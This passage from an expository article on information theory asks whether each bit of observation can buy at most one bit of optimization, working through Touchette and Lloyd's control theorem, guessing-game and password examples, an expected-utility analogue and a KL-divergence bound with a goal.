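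Lapidoth and Wang constructed this channel for a different purpose, to show that a helper who takes earlier coin flips into account can do better than one who reports only on the current flips. Shannon showed that a sender who sees the full state gains nothing from remembering old states, but memory helps here because the helper can't describe both coins with one bit.

### When an observation adds nothing

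At the other extreme, an observation may tell the sender something about the state without raising the capacity. In *When is Noisy State Information at the Encoder as Useless as No Information...*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied channels where the receiver knows the state and the sender, who has two possible actions, observes it unreliably. This setup fits Wentworth's formula if the outcome includes the state, so that the onlooker sees it too.

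An observation provably adds nothing if it carries at most ρ²/(2e²) nats of information about the state, where ρ is the probability of the least likely state and a nat is about 1.44 bits. If the state has two equally likely values, this threshold is about 0.024 bits. An observation that is right 59% of the time falls just below it.

A sender that acts on a poor clue will sometimes choose the wrong action for the state. The receiver doesn't see the clue, so it can't tell when this has happened, and the message becomes harder to read. Below the threshold, the sender loses more from this than it gains by adapting to the state.

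The threshold is conservative. A stronger version of the theorem implies that an observation of a two-valued state can be correct up to 68% of the time, whichever value the state has, and still add nothing. In one example, the sender gains nothing from seeing the state about 90% of the time, although even seeing it every time would raise the capacity only from 0.31 to 0.32 bits.

The theorem requires the receiver to know the state. In the xor example, where the receiver sees only Y, an observation of the coin that is right 59% of the time raises the capacity from 0 to about 0.023 bits, which equals the information the observation carries about the coin. The theorem also requires that there be only two actions. Xu and colleagues give an example with three actions in which any nonzero chance of seeing the state raises the capacity.

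## Does one bit buy one bit if optimization means reducing entropy?

More than twenty years before Wentworth asked his question, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd studied a very similar problem but measured optimization differently. A controller such as a thermostat does its job when a system that could have started in many states ends up in only a few, so they measured control by how much it lowers the entropy of the system's state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", because each bit a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one additional bit.

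This is Wentworth's conjecture with entropy reduction in place of capacity. It is true, but only if we compare the controller that observes with a blind one that may start from a different, easier situation.

### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The controller observes X, perhaps only in part. The theorem is

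H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A),

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. The environment's rule P(Y|X,A) is the same for both policies. I(X;A) is the information that the actions carry about the starting state, which can't exceed what the controller has observed.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, has three steps.

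1. Group the cases by action. Whenever the policy plays a, the starting state has the distribution P(X|A=a). A blind policy that always played a would have exactly the same results from that starting distribution. Within each group, entropy therefore falls by at most B.
2. Average over the groups, weighting each by how often the policy plays that action. This gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Put the groups back together. Forgetting which action the policy played can't make the outcome more certain, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). It follows that H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

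B has to cover every starting distribution because an observation sorts the starting states into groups, and a blind policy may do far better on one of these groups than on the original mixture.

In a more physical proof from 2000, they treated the system, the controller and the surroundings as one closed system that conserves entropy. They compared the controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about gas molecules to lower the entropy of the gas. dr s had suspected that thermodynamics would impose a limit of this kind.

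Touchette and Lloyd's main example is the xor example again. The system is a fair coin, and the controller can leave it alone or turn it over. Turning it over only swaps the two states, so a blind controller can't lower the entropy from any starting distribution, and B is 0. A controller that sees the coin can always make it show 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy for 1 bit of observation. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it observes 0.53 bits and removes 0.53 bits.

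The same example refuted Wentworth's bonus conjecture, which also used the information in the actions as its limit. But the actions of his sighted system depended partly on a random goal. Touchette and Lloyd's controller always aims for 0, so its action copies the coin and carries the whole bit.

### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, uses a game in which a computer draws a random five-bit string and a player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the output.

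A blind player can do no better than enter the same string every time, say 11111. Across the 32 possible strings, the output is then 00000 twice and never 11111, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and fill the rest with 1s. With four bits visible, this turns every string that ends in 1 into 00000.

| Bits seen | Output entropy | Reduction from the latest bit |
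|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits the total reduction but not each bit's contribution.

B is 1 bit in this game. If the computer's string is either 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always enters 11111 gets 00000 every time and removes 1 bit. No blind player can remove more, because entering a fixed string merges at most two of the computer's strings into one. The theorem therefore limits the total reduction to 5 bits for a player who sees four bits and 6 for one who sees all five. The actual reductions are 2.17 and 5. Because the reduction with four bits is less than half its limit, seeing the fifth bit can add 2.83 bits of reduction without violating the theorem.

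### The lock again

The password example needs a small change before the theorem can apply to it. In Wentworth's version, a wrong guess makes the outcome 0, so a blind sender gets 0 nearly every time, which is useless for sending a message but ideal for lowering entropy.

Suppose instead that the state consists of a random 50-bit password and a register of a million random bits. Entering the right password sets the register to all 0s, and entering a wrong one leaves it unchanged.

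A controller that sees the password always resets the register. The entropy falls from 1,000,050 bits to 50, since the password is still random. A blind controller succeeds once in 2^50 tries and removes about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50-bit password therefore lets a controller remove about a million more bits of entropy than it could blind.

The theorem still holds, because B also covers starting distributions in which the password has a single known value and only the register is random. A blind policy can enter that value every time and remove all million bits, so B is 1,000,000 and the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050. By this standard, the sighted controller does no better than the best blind one, and seeing the password is worth nothing. I think most people asking what a password is worth would want to compare controllers that face the same uncertainty.

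That comparison can fail even with a single bit. *Proof Explained* has a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output a random one of the 31 strings other than 00000. Suppose the player knows the computer's string is equally likely to be 10101 or 11111. One bit of observation tells the player which to enter, so the output is always 00000 and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, so the one observed bit makes a difference of 3.48 bits. But B is 0 in this game, because a blind player who starts with a known string can always enter it. The theorem's limit is therefore 1 bit, which the sighted player exactly reaches.

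The 2000 wording is thus easy to misread when it says that one bit of information allows at most one bit beyond what is possible without it. The 2004 paper states explicitly that the blind maximum is taken over all starting distributions. Yet even there, Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the difference between the blind and sighted final entropies, divided by the information gathered, and treat 1 as the best possible value. If both controllers start from the same distribution, the password controller's efficiency is about 20,000.

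When every action is reversible, each observed bit allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction from the same starting distribution. A reversible action only relabels the states, so taking it blindly leaves the entropy unchanged, whatever the starting distribution. A blind controller can therefore remove 0 bits at best, and a sighted controller can remove at most as many bits as it observes.

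Resetting the register isn't reversible, since it turns 2^1,000,000 possible contents into one. On dr s's reversible tape, a lock would have to swap the register with a blank region, which would then hold the million random bits. The entropy of the register would fall by a million bits, but the entropy of the whole tape could fall by at most 50 bits. This limit is close to the bound Wentworth hoped for on control over the whole world, and it isn't trivial because X excludes the controller.

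### Working backwards from results

The theorem also implies that if a policy removes more than B bits of entropy, its actions must carry information about the starting state at least equal to the excess over B. An observer can infer this from the states before and after, without seeing the actions or anything inside the controller.

The estimate can be far too low. In the original guessing game, a player who sees four bits lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. Subtracting the baseline of 1 bit leaves 1.17, so an observer can conclude only that the player used at least 1.17 bits, although the player used 4.

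Much of the shortfall comes from step 3 of the proof, which replaces H(Y|A) with the larger H(Y). Keeping H(Y|A), which is about 0.94 bits here, raises the estimate to 3.06. But calculating H(Y|A) requires knowing the actions, and an observer who knows them can usually calculate I(X;A) directly.

*Proof Explained* also suggests testing the same policy on other starting distributions. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits is always right and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which shows that the player uses at least 3 bits of information. In the harsher version of the game, where B is 0, the same test shows that the player uses at least 4.

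At the other extreme, an environment may send every string to 00000 whatever the player does. The entropy then falls by up to 5 bits, B is 5, and we can learn nothing about the player from the reduction. Chaotic systems tend to increase entropy instead. If a small range of possible states doubles in width at every step under any action, the entropy grows by 1 bit per step with a blind controller, and a sighted one has to gather at least 1 bit per step to stop that growth.

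A controller can also waste information it observes. Suppose the temperature in a room follows a bell curve around the target, and the thermometer adds independent noise with the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects the whole measured error replaces the temperature's variation with the thermometer's noise, so it doesn't reduce the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd showed that scaling the correction to the reliability of the reading avoids this waste. Here that means correcting half the measured error, which reduces the entropy by the full half bit.

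### Why expected utility gives no useful bound

A room that is always at 5 degrees has as little entropy as one always at 20. Entropy reduction measures how reliably a controller produces a result, not whether anyone wants that result. *Proof Explained* therefore asks whether a similar theorem holds for expected utility, the average value of the outcomes on some scale of preferences.

A commenter tried the obvious analogue for expected utility, still letting the blind policy start from any distribution. The information term disappeared, and the resulting bound was that no policy can improve expected utility by more than the best blind policy can from the best starting distribution.

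The reply to the comment explained why. Any policy's expected improvement is a weighted average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so at least one pair must do at least as well as the average. A blind policy can therefore start in that state with certainty, always play that action, and match or beat any sighted policy.

If the password opens a safe containing £1,000,000, for example, a sighted policy gains £1,000,000 every time. A blind policy does too if the password has one known value and the policy always enters it. The bound is £1,000,000 whether or not the policy observes anything. With a random password, a blind policy would expect to gain about a billionth of a pound.

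This doesn't happen with entropy, because a system that starts in a known state has no entropy to remove. The commenter called the free choice of starting distribution "cheating". With a fixed starting distribution, information can clearly help, but the person who replied had looked for a general, elegant way to express this and hadn't found one.

### Distance from a goal

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, proved a version of the theorem that has a goal and also keeps the starting distribution fixed. The goal is a probability distribution G over outcomes, which may depend on the starting state. The policy's loss is its distance from this goal, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces from a given starting state, the divergence is

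D(G‖P) = Σ G(y) log₂ (G(y)/P(y)),

and the loss L is the average of this over starting states. When the goal is a single outcome, the divergence is simply log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of achieving it. A policy that succeeds half the time from every starting state has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always succeeds has a loss of 0.

The theorem compares a policy with the best policy that has less information. If the less informed policy is blind, it states that

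L(best blind) − L(policy) ≤ I(X;A) + C√L(policy),

where C depends on the distribution of starting states. When the less informed policy can still see something, I(X;A) becomes the information that the actions carry beyond what that policy sees. The correction term C√L vanishes for a policy that achieves its goal perfectly, and the limit is then exactly one for one.

Suppose it rains half the time, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to go out suitably equipped for the weather. The best blind policy takes the umbrella at random half the time, so it succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. (Always taking the umbrella would also succeed half the time overall. But it would never succeed in dry weather, which makes its loss infinite.)

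Someone who checks the weather and equips themselves correctly 99% of the time has a loss of only 0.014 bits, so the improvement is about 0.986 bits. If the remaining 1% are wrong choices about the umbrella, however, the actions carry only 0.919 bits about the weather. This is less than the improvement, so the theorem would be false here without the correction term. In this example C = 1.84 is large enough, and the correction is then about 0.22 bits. The theorem therefore implies that the actions carry at least 0.76 bits.

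The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is uninformative here. Someone who always stays at home always gets the same outcome, failure, and so removes the full bit of uncertainty about the weather. Someone who checks the weather removes only 0.92 bits, because they occasionally fail.

Measuring distance from a goal also changes the result for the lock. Let the goal be a register full of 0s. A blind policy that guesses the password at random succeeds with probability 2^−50, whatever the password is, so its loss is 50 bits. A policy that sees the password has a loss of 0. With the same starting distribution for both policies, 50 bits of observation reduce the loss by exactly 50 bits. The result is the same whether the register holds a thousand bits or a million, because the loss depends only on the probability of success.

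The fellow's theorem also has a practical advantage. A simple iterative calculation finds the smallest blind loss if every outcome the goal calls for is possible, whereas finding B in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem can require searching all starting distributions.

These theorems concern information about the state of an environment whose laws are fixed. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much an optimal policy reveals about the laws themselves. They considered an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They proved that learning a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward gives exactly n log₂ m bits about those probabilities. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.
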